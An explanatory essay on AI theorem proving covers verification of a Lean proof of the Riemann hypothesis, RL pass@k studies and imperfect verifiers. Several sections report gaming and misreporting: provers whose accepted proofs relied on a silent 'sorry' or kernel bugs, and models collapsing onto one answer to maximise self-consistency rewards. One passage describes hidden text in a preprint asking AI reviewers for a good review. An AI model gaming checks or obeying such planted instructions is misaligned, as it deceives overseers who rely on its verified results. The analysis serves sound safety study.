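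The result applies to a translator that must handle every text and always answer correctly. A translator could instead leave some texts untranslated or require a proof that n exists, as Mathlib's `Nat.find` does. The theorem therefore rules out a complete guarantee but leaves open how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary mathematics.

Meta's project to translate 26 textbooks into Lean produced about 45,000 declarations. Meta's researchers reported that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but the Lean user Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Other AI systems had done most of the faithfulness checks. AI may be better at finding a discrepancy when someone tells it where to look. GPT-6 Astra identified each of the two Navier–Stokes differences in just over three minutes, but Bastounis and colleagues had pointed it to the right places and had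 to check the details by hand afterwards.

### Checking the Riemann proof

Eight days before Alpöge announced his proof, Xena published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions to assess the Riemann proof.

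Alpöge did not write the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a single line in Mathlib. The statement is that every zero of the zeta function lies on the critical line, excluding the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point 1, where the function is infinite but Lean still assigns it a value. Specialists had to confirm that this statement and Mathlib's definition of the zeta function mean what they should. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. The test is useful because a mistaken definition would probably break the equivalence.

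The other three questions were mostly for machines. The table gives the main checks by Sutherland and by Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo. Its five theorems are the Riemann Hypothesis and four related results.

| Check | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Sutherland, Rubinstein | No errors |
| Compare the five theorems with a trusted file | Sutherland, using con-leche | All five match |
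| List the axioms | Sutherland, Rubinstein | Only the three standard ones |
| Official kernel, file by file | Sutherland, Rubinstein | Accepted every file |
| Nanoda, whole proof | Sutherland, Rubinstein | Accepted |
| Con-leche, whole proof | Sutherland | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Lean4lean, file by file | Sutherland | Accepted every file, five of them after he raised a limit on computing steps |

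Dozens of other people compiled the code too. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on a machine without a network connection reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte exported proof exactly. Sutherland confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, which rules out a hidden change to a definition. He compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string fault that Trail of Bits found, but the list of axioms shows that the proof does not use `native_decide`.

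The certificate of 21 November stated slightly more than Sutherland's own record showed at that point. It lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. As of 22 November, two of Sutherland's runs of that kernel on the whole export were unfinished, although the kernel had accepted every file separately. Other people's runs may have finished sooner. The 76,000-line version has identical theorem statements and passed all six of Rubinstein's kernels, which largely settles the matter.

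The certificate also states that con-leche and con-ron "cannot accept a false proof", which is too strong given de Moura's caveats about compilers. Claude also took part in several supposedly separate steps. It helped write the proof, wrote con-leche, and ran the checks for both Sutherland and Rubinstein through the programming tool Claude Code. But people wrote nanoda and lean4lean, and Sutherland and Rubinstein published their logs so that others could repeat the work. According to Xataka, Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong at "approximately zero", and the evidence supports very high confidence.

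Alpöge released only a four-page note with the code, so there was no full written proof that could differ from the code. People are now writing readable accounts of the proof, and those could differ from it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute still requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize.

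### Exploits during training

The best-known case of a large model exploiting Lean is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. In April 2025, Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs in the model's paper were false. According to a contributor to the discussion that Rute started, the cause was the tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal. In Lean 4.9.0, when the search failed, `apply?` sometimes closed the goal with `sorry` and gave no warning. The proof then appeared complete, though its list of axioms would have revealed the `sorry`.

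This shows that the finished model produced such proofs and that its developers' checks missed them, but not how the model came to produce them. If the same version of Lean supplied the rewards and nobody inspected the axioms, a false proof would have received the same reward as a real one, and training would have made the trick more common. The model could also have tried `apply?` because people use it in ordinary proofs. Within two weeks, Lean users were discussing how to make proof checks in reinforcement learning more robust, because they expected models to find exploits.

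The evidence from smaller systems is clearer, and none of it shows a model that learned during training to exploit a bug in Lean's kernel. HyperTree Proof Search found its "proof" that 2 = 3 during training, but in a simple test language. NanoProof's false proofs had skipped the kernel, and the `apply?` fault was outside it. The Collatz exploit did use kernel bugs, but it came from a project on a single problem, and de Moura's account does not suggest that a model learned the trick from its training reward.

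Developers can prevent the known exploits with little effort by locking the theorem statement in advance, rejecting extra axioms, and checking finished proofs outside the process that produced them. New kernel bugs are harder to guard against because a prover that makes millions of attempts is, in effect, also testing the kernel for faults.

### What "perfect" can mean

A kernel can be perfect relative to a formal statement and a short list of assumptions. For con-leche and con-ron, the main assumptions are that the set theory is consistent, that the consistency proof is valid, and that compilers and computers run the programs correctly. People can examine each assumption, and none becomes less likely to hold as the theorem gets harder.

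The Collatz case showed that two kernels from 2026 were not enough against a capable AI system. Its effect on existing mathematics was limited because people could repair both kernels and recheck old proofs, and any proof that depended on the bug would then fail.

It would be far more damaging if the current versions of both con-leche and con-ron accepted a proof of `False` from the three standard axioms. That would mean that the consistency proof was faulty, that something had gone wrong in how both programs ran, or that the set theory was inconsistent. An inconsistency in the set theory would threaten much of ordinary mathematics as well as Lean.

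The Riemann certificate could also fail to prove the Riemann Hypothesis even if every kernel worked correctly. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function contained a serious mistake, the 17 million lines would still be a valid proof, but of a different statement.

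## Whether the reward creates ability or brings out what the model already had

A language model is trained on a great deal of mathematics before anyone rewards it for a proof. The reward may then teach the model to do something new, or only make it do more often what it could already do occasionally. A machine-checked proof of a famous problem does not show which of these happened. The argument that a checker can take AI past human ability depends on training continuing to produce proofs that were previously out of reach. If the reward only brings out existing ability, training will stop helping once the model reliably does everything it could already do occasionally.

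Researchers test this by comparing a base model, which has finished pretraining but has had no reinforcement learning, with a copy that has had it. They give both models many attempts at the same problems and count how many problems each solves at least once.

### Pass@k with two problems

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

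pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark score is the average, over all problems, of how often the model solves each one. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 60% of the time but B only 0.1% of the time.

| Attempts | Base, A | Base, B | Base, average | Trained, A | Trained, B | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 60% | 0.1% | 30% |
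| 16 | 81.5% | 14.9% | 48.2% | 100% | 1.6% | 50.8% |
| 256 | 100% | 92.4% | 96.2% | 100% | 22.6% | 61.3% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt and slightly better with 16, but the base model is well ahead with 256. If the success rate on B had stayed at 1%, the two models would have tied at 256 attempts, and training would have saved attempts without adding any solutions. Training adds a solution only if it raises pass@k at large k, for example by raising the success rate on B from one in a million to 1%.

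In that case, the base model would have had about a 0.03% chance of solving B in 256 attempts, so the test would count B as a new ability. But the base model could still have solved B with enough attempts, because language models give almost every string of text a nonzero probability. In this dispute, a "new" solution means one that the base model would not find within a practical number of attempts.

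### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. The main models they tested on mathematics came from the open Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. On every mathematical benchmark, the trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds.

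In one experiment, they trained the smallest Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, other problems | Pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

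Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell slightly. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained counterpart solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Guessing explains some of the base model's correct answers, but probably not most of them. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used. To check for guessing, they read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. In five of six clear cases, the base model had reached the answer by sound reasoning at least once, compared with four of six for the trained model.

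Yue and colleagues conclude that current training methods do not take a model beyond what its base model can already do. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every number of attempts they tested.

Their evidence that training adds little is stronger than their evidence that it removes abilities. Of the six training algorithms they compared, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts on the 821 test problems. The programming results also include an exception, a sampled problem that the trained model solved and its starting model did not.

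AlphaZero shows that a reward can create ability, since it began with random play and without human games to study. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models differ because there are vastly more possible texts than moves in Go. A model needs its pretraining to produce anything sensible, but pretraining also determines which solutions it tries, and the reward can reinforce only those.

### The same effect in Lean

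Formal proof removes the problem of lucky guesses, because the kernel checks the whole argument. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO, which compares attempts at the same theorem, to train a version of DeepSeek's prover on 9,600 Lean theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained prover did better than the original with up to 16 attempts. Its lead shrank with more attempts, and it did worse than the original at the largest numbers, up to 512.

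He and colleagues explain this by pointing out that raising pass@512 depends mainly on making rare proofs more likely. Suppose training multiplies the probability of success by 1.2. For a theorem that the prover solves half the time, pass@512 is already almost 100% and can hardly rise. For a theorem that it solves once in 512 attempts, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%, while pass@1 barely changes.

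When He and colleagues compared the probabilities of correct proofs before and after training, they found that GRPO had usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs but almost never that of the least likely, a pattern they call rank bias. GRPO's formula does not favour likely proofs, so they suspect the bias comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns rewards into changes in the network.

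Their remedy is to reward unusual proofs more. A correct proof earns about 0.75 if it is the likeliest of the model's 32 attempts and about 1 if it is the least likely. Failed proofs still earn 0. The researchers also tried training on each batch of attempts two or three times. Once the likely proofs have reached the limit on how much one batch can change their probability, further passes mostly raise the probability of the rare ones.

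Without training, the prover solved 7,707 of the 9,600 theorems in 32 attempts each. With standard GRPO it solved 7,860 over the course of training, and with both remedies it solved 8,065. In a larger run, the revised method raised the share of held-out theorems solved in 128 attempts from 83.1% to 88.8%. On the miniF2F benchmark, the share solved rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%.

The kernel checked proofs the same way in all these runs, so the loss at large k came from how training used the results. However, the experiment could not show much about entirely new abilities, because He and colleagues chose most of their theorems from those another prover had already solved. They did this because a theorem that nobody can solve gives no training signal, but it excluded the theorems most likely to require new abilities.

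### Replies and later evidence

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. The best-known reply, ProRL (2025), argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve.

Reinforcement learning may create new abilities by making the model more reliable at small tasks it can already do sometimes, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It then writes the whole proof with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, and would almost certainly fail in 256 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the probability becomes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The model can now prove a theorem that was out of reach in practice, without having learned any new kind of step.

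This works only if the training set contains easier problems that use the same steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) largely accepts Yue and colleagues' account of standard training. It attributes the limit to problems on which every attempt fails, because they give no signal even though they most need new patterns of reasoning. The paper argues that training on them needs some outside structure, such as a curriculum. AlphaProof's variants of a hard problem also provide such structure.

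Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual choices that training changes. They used a base model with 4 billion parameters and 120 AIME problems, on which training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then ran the base and trained models side by side, using the trained model's choice of next token where the two differed and the base model's everywhere else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but the combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

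The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with "Alright" and let it write the rest itself, its score rose to 13.2%, which was a surprisingly large part of the gain from training.

These results suggest that the base model already had most of the necessary skill, but they do not show that training merely strengthened its existing preferences. Zhang and colleagues tested that possibility with power sampling, which here raises the probability of every response to the fourth power and rescales the results. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. This helped a little on an easier benchmark, but on the AIME problems a version of it scored 9.8%, no better than the unmodified base model.

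The few changed tokens can also have a large effect. In the worked search for n + k ≤ m + k, whether the prover made progress depended on the choice between `cases k` and `induction k`, which differ by one word. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the borrowed tokens redirected whole solutions, which became nearly twice as long as the base model's.

The results at larger k are mixed. With 16 attempts, the trained model solved 40% of the problems and the base model 30%, so training still helped. With 256 attempts, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% and the trained model alone 61.4%, so the base model's variety still helped too. But the combination ran both models at every step, so it used more computing for the same number of attempts.

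### Search reaches proofs that sampling misses

Pass@k measures success over separate attempts, each written from start to finish. A search-based prover can keep the good part of a failed attempt and continue from there. In the example with ten steps at 30% each, a model that writes whole proofs needs about 169,000 attempts on average. If a perfect judge confirmed each correct step, the model would need only about 33 single-step attempts, because each step takes 1/0.3 tries on average. Real provers fall in between, since Lean can confirm that a tactic is valid but not that it is useful, and the critic only estimates how promising the new goal is.

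The limit that Yue and colleagues measured therefore does not apply to a model combined with search. A prover that also trains on the proofs its search finds can learn from proofs it would almost never have sampled whole. HyperTree Proof Search gives some evidence that this adds ability, since its network did better when it kept learning than when it stopped, with the same number of attempts. AlphaProof's test-time training goes further by generating easier problems where they are missing, though it is unclear how much they contribute.

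Training that makes a model repeat itself can also hurt search. In one NanoProof run, Kripner and Straka found that duplicate suggestions left 32% of the goals with fewer different tactics to try. Forcing more variety in the first token of each tactic raised the score on miniF2F's validation problems by 2 percentage points in short searches. A training method that suppresses rare proofs could therefore leave the search with fewer approaches to try.

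### Specialised provers and general models

If kernel rewards were the main source of proving ability, systems trained specifically to write Lean should be well ahead of general-purpose models. Results on the 2025 Putnam competition show no such lead. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, a specialised prover from ByteDance, solved 11 of the 12 problems. AxiomProver, from Axiom Math, solved all 12. Numina-Lean-Agent, an open-source system that gives a general-purpose model tools for working in Lean, also solved all 12. Harmonic's Aristotle, which combines a specially trained search model with informal reasoning, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

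A difference of one problem means little, and a perfect score can't show which system would do better on harder problems. The scores also don't account for computing time. They show that a general-purpose model with good tools can reach the same level, but not how much kernel training would improve it.

The two approaches can also be combined. Kripner and Straka cite BFS-Prover-V2, a specialised prover that solved 86.1% of the miniF2F test problems by itself and 95.1% when Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the proofs.

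A verified version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, is further evidence for general models. De Moura reported in March 2026 that a general-purpose AI "with no special training for theorem proving" had translated zlib from C into Lean. The translation passed zlib's test suite, and the AI then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The theorem holds at every compression level for data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte).

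A "compressor" and decompressor that only copied their input would satisfy the same kind of equation, so the theorem does not establish that the program makes files smaller. But proving the theorem for a real compression method requires long arguments about working software, and de Moura says people had not expected AI to manage this yet. He also describes ten AI agents that built a small programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems about it and its compiler, while he wrote none of the code.

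The model may have seen Lean in training even if it had "no special training". In the same talk, de Moura called Mathlib "the dataset every AI math system trains on". The developers could also have rewarded the model for solving Lean problems, since a company can include such problems in the training of a general-purpose model.

Tools outside the model can matter as much as its training. Ju and colleagues built an agent, Rethlas, that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and could search about 13.6 million mathematical statements. Rethlas solved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014, using a published result by Jensen that the search tool found. On another research question, they report that Rethlas found a proof while the newer GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its website, gave a completely wrong one. This was only one question, but it suggests that access to the literature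 can help more than a newer model.

Rethlas wrote its proof of Anderson's problem in ordinary language, and another AI agent checked it before a separate system translated it into Lean. Lean's kernel therefore did not guide the search for the main argument, though the formal version filled some gaps in it.

### What the 2026 results reveal about training

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar order. An internal model found the argument and GPT-6 Astra formalised it afterwards, so the kernel certified the result but did not guide the main search. Kernel verdicts may still have been among the rewards in the internal model's training. OpenAI disclosed that it began training that model on 28 August, only days before the effort started, and moved the agents to a further-trained version during the effort, but its announcement gives no information about the reward.

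The training data is uncertain too. Tristan Buckmaster had been putting drafts of his related work with Alpöge into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. He says he twice asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer to that question. OpenAI says it did not look up any user's data for the project. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it does not rule this out. If the data did help, part of the model's ability could have come from human ideas rather than from reward.

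According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI said that a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, disproved an 80-year-old conjecture on how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. eWeek also reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof. This counts against the view that such results require a dedicated theorem prover, but mathematical rewards may still have been part of the model's broader training.

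In Anthropic's Fermat formalisation, Claude's agents relied on the Lean kernel's verdicts throughout the project, not just to certify the finished proof. An agent can correct its work after an error message without any change to the network's parameters, so the agents' use of Lean cannot show whether Anthropic also used kernel verdicts as rewards when it trained Claude.

Without details of the rewards and the training data, outsiders can't tell from these proofs whether kernel rewards created the ability to find them or the base models already had it. The pass@k studies don't settle the question, because they tested much smaller models on problems with known answers. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens, so it resembles the tests with very large k, where training helped least. But its agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and built on each other's work, whereas the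 attempts in those tests were independent.

A company could settle the question with a controlled comparison of three copies of one pretrained model. The first would learn only to follow instructions and use tools. The second would also get reinforcement learning on tasks other than formal proof, such as writing programs that are checked by tests. The third would get the same amount of reinforcement learning as the second, but with kernel rewards for part of it. All three would attempt the same open problems with the same tools and a wide range of computing budgets, and a kernel would check their final proofs. The problems behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would be a natural choice if the model's training data predated their release.

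If the first copy caught up at large computing budgets, reinforcement learning would mainly have reduced the computing needed to solve the problems. If the second and third copies both stayed ahead by the same margin, the ability would have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from kernel rewards in particular. Kernel rewards would have created new ability only if the third copy kept solving problems that the other two could not solve at any computing budget the company could provide.

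## How much of the advantage survives when the checker is imperfect

Kernel rewards exist only for problems that someone has written in a formal language. A person or an AI model has to judge a proof in ordinary English, a medical answer or an essay, and both sometimes accept wrong answers. A fallible judge can still help if the answers it accepts are better on average than the ones it receives. How much it helps depends largely on how often it errs compared with how often the generator succeeds.

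### The generator–verifier gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a formal measure of this help. Let J(G) be the average quality of the answers from a generator G, and let J(G | V) be the average quality of those that remain after a verifier V has filtered them. The gap is

gap(G, V) = J(G | V) − J(G).

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a problem, and 40 are right. If the verifier accepts 50 answers, of which 35 are right, accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, a gap of 30 percentage points. A generator that is already right 99% of the time can improve very little, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the largest possible gain. Here that is 60 points, so the relative gap is 0.5. A perfect checker has a relative gap of 1 whenever at least one attempt succeeds.

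The study measured the gap for base models that judged their own answers. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each one once.

| Task | Gap when models judged their own answers |
|---|---|
| School and competition mathematics | Positive for medium and large models that reasoned before judging, but almost none for the smallest |
| Trivia questions | Below 1 percentage point for every model, though the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly |
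| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | Only for models with about 70 billion parameters; accuracy for the largest Qwen-2 model rose from 8.8% to 25.8% |

The trivia result is easy to explain, because checking who won a war takes the same knowledge as answering the question. The Sudoku result is more surprising, because a short program can check a completed grid without error. Yet most of the models could not check grids well enough to improve on their own answers, even with instructions on how to do it. A language model may therefore be a poor verifier even for a task that is easy to verify in Wei's sense. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen far more examples of checking mathematics than of checking Sudoku during pretraining.

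In experiments that paired different models, the gap grew with the verifier's size and shrank with the generator's, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to detect. Having a small model check a larger one did not always help, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise a very capable system with a weaker one.

Models of every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters had a gap close to zero after two or three rounds of self-training on the answers they had accepted. They succeeded more often when given a few attempts, but less often when given many. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with verifiable rewards. The models may have failed to identify rare correct answers and so converged on common wrong ones.

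### Recognising a fact and stating it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) examined how the gap for factual questions arises. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, so that they knew exactly what their models' training data contained. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each fact.

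The models learned to recognise an invented fact as correct before they could state it. Later training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to state the invented facts much more than their ability to recognise them. When the researchers changed an answer and trained on the new version, the models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted both as correct when asked. A verifier with this flaw would accept outdated answers, and ordinary training data seldom includes an explicit statement that an old fact no longer holds.

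These results are compatible with the near-zero gap on trivia because the two groups measured different things. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested models on candidate answers supplied by the researchers, while Song and colleagues tested each model on its own answers. A model that answers "London" when asked for the capital of France will probably accept that answer when it checks its work, even if it would reject "Banana". The gap also usually closed once a model had seen a fact often enough in training, and Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. These models could both state and recognise the more recent share prices and basketball scores, which many websites record. They could not do both for winning lottery numbers from any year between 2002 and 2024.

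### False acceptances on hard problems

Let p be the generator's success rate and f the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and assume that it accepts every correct answer. In N attempts, it accepts Np correct answers and N(1 − p)f wrong ones. The correct share of the accepted answers is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Take a prover that succeeds once in a million attempts, p = 0.000001, and a verifier that accepts one wrong proof in a thousand, f = 0.001. A million attempts yield on average one correct proof and about 1,000 wrong ones that pass. The correct share is

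0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.1%.

When f = 0, only correct proofs pass, so the share of accepted proofs that are correct is 100%, however small p is. Real kernels have had faults, so their f is very small but not zero. The table gives the share of accepted proofs that are correct for other values.

| Success rate p | f = 10% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.0001% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
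| 50% | 90.9% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 91.0% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 50% | 100% |

For half of the accepted proofs to be correct, f, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong proofs, has to be about as small as p, the prover's chance of success per attempt. A verifier that rejects 99.9% of wrong proofs works very well for homework, but if the prover solves a problem only once in a million attempts, the verifier will accept about 1,000 wrong proofs for every correct one. High accuracy on ordinary problems is therefore a poor guide to how well a verifier will do on open ones. A system trained on the proofs accepted in this case would also learn almost entirely from wrong ones.

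False rejections do less harm than false acceptances. If the verifier also rejected half of the correct proofs, the share of accepted proofs that are correct in the example would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. With f = 0, rejecting half of the correct proofs would only double the number of attempts needed.

As with kernels, extra checks would help greatly if their errors were independent. A second check would raise the correct share from 0.1% to 50%, and a third to 99.9%. But repeated verdicts from one model tend to miss the same errors. When the models in *Mind the Gap* scored their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Combining three ways of asking for a verdict raised the gap for the largest Qwen-2 model from at most 2.5 points to 3.65, an improvement far short of the thousandfold reduction in errors that independent checks would give.

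### What optimisation adds

The formula treats f as fixed, but search and training increase it because they favour whatever the verifier accepts. Song and colleagues saw a mild version of this in tournaments where a model compared answers in pairs and kept the winners. Later rounds generally improved accuracy less than earlier ones because the remaining wrong answers were more often ones that the model misjudged.

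The standard measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They needed a true score that they could compute millions of times, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and called its ratings the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict those ratings, then optimised a language model against a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

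When they generated n answers and kept the one that the proxy rated highest, the gain in gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones. For the best of n answers, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α reflects how useful the proxy is at the start, and β reflects how quickly its errors offset that usefulness. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

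With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. On the same curve, choosing the best of about 200 billion would be no better than taking the first answer. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of similar shape, with log d in place of the last d. Larger proxies and more training data for them reduced the decline but did not remove it. With a sound kernel and a faithful statement there is no such peak, because the proxy and the true goal (a valid proof) are the same. The models in these experiments were small by current standards and the gold score itself came from a model, so the shape of the curves is more informative than the numbers.

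A verifier built from the generator's own answers can fail completely. Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each mathematics problem many times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. This is a sensible proxy at first, because if the right answer comes up 40% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10%, the most common answer is right. Early in training, the method worked about as well as rewards based on the true answers. After longer training, performance collapsed because the model had learned to earn the full reward by giving much the same final answer to every problem. Stopping early prevents the collapse, but knowing when to stop requires at least a few true answers.

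People also exploit AI judges by hiding instructions to them, a trick that would not work on a kernel. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the research sleuth Nick Brown found an instruction in a preprint's figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph, asking AI reviewers for a balanced but ultimately good review. The paper had also appeared in a journal, whose publisher has now retracted it.

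### Graders trained on proofs

Developers have nonetheless trained useful graders for proofs in ordinary language. The best-documented is the verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025. The verifier reads a proof, lists any faults and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, ½ if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. DeepSeek trained it to match experts' scores for proofs of competition problems.

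A verifier trained only on scores can earn its reward by giving a bad proof a low score for an invented reason. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults the verifier listed were real. After DeepSeek added this judgment to the verifier's reward, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

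DeepSeek then trained the generator against the verifier. The generator had to write a proof and assess it, with a weight of 0.76 on the proof's score and 0.24 on the assessment's. A flawed proof therefore earned a higher reward when the assessment identified the flaw than when it called the proof perfect. As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, which is how the gap closed in *Mind the Gap*. DeepSeek responded by running the verifier many times on each difficult proof, keeping only the criticisms that the meta-verifier confirmed, and using the result as a new training label. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced all human labels.

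Using a lot of compute per problem, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. A learned grader can evidently bring a prover to the level of the best human contestants. But the generator solved most of these problems fairly often, so even with a modest f, most of the accepted proofs were correct. The results don't show how well the grader would work if only one attempt in a million succeeded, and the confirmed criticisms still come from related models that may overlook the same errors.

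Outside mathematics, a common substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular question. A model judges each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advice to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 1 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 6/9, or about 0.67. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, found that training on such scores gave better answers to health questions than training on one overall rating from a model.

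Narrow questions are easier to judge, so there are fewer false acceptances on whatever the rubric covers. But an answer can meet every criterion and still contain a dangerous mistake that the rubric's author did not foresee. More training against the rubric could then make that mistake more common, as it did with the proxies that Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied.

### Weak judges and strong provers

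A more hopeful result from theoretical computer science is that a weak judge can sometimes check a much stronger prover by asking it questions. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls, and a prover claims that their colours differ. The judge puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. The prover can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

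In this game, f does not depend on how clever the prover is, and the judge can make it as small as she likes by playing more rounds. A learned grader offers neither guarantee. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a judge with limited computing time can use methods of this kind to check any claim in the class PSPACE. This class covers problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an enormous amount of time. These methods work only if the prover cannot predict the judge's random choices and the claim has an exact mathematical form.

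Debate is an attempt to extend the idea to questions in ordinary language. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. If one system presents an argument of 1,000 steps and the other denies the conclusion, they settle which half contains the disagreement, then which half of that half, and after about ten exchanges a single step remains for the judge to check. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, this lets a judge with limited computing time decide any question in PSPACE. If a single system presented its answer, the judge could check only answers to questions in NP, a class believed to be smaller.

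The theory assumes that the judge decides the last step correctly and that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how the second assumption can fail. A dishonest debater may make a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. The honest debater can then be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to identify the faulty step. Many practical questions also depend on the evidence as a whole rather than on any single step.

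Experiments have been encouraging under favourable conditions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But the debaters' advantage was access to the text, not greater skill at reasoning. A program also marked which of their quotations came from the story, so the judges had a sound checker for quotations.

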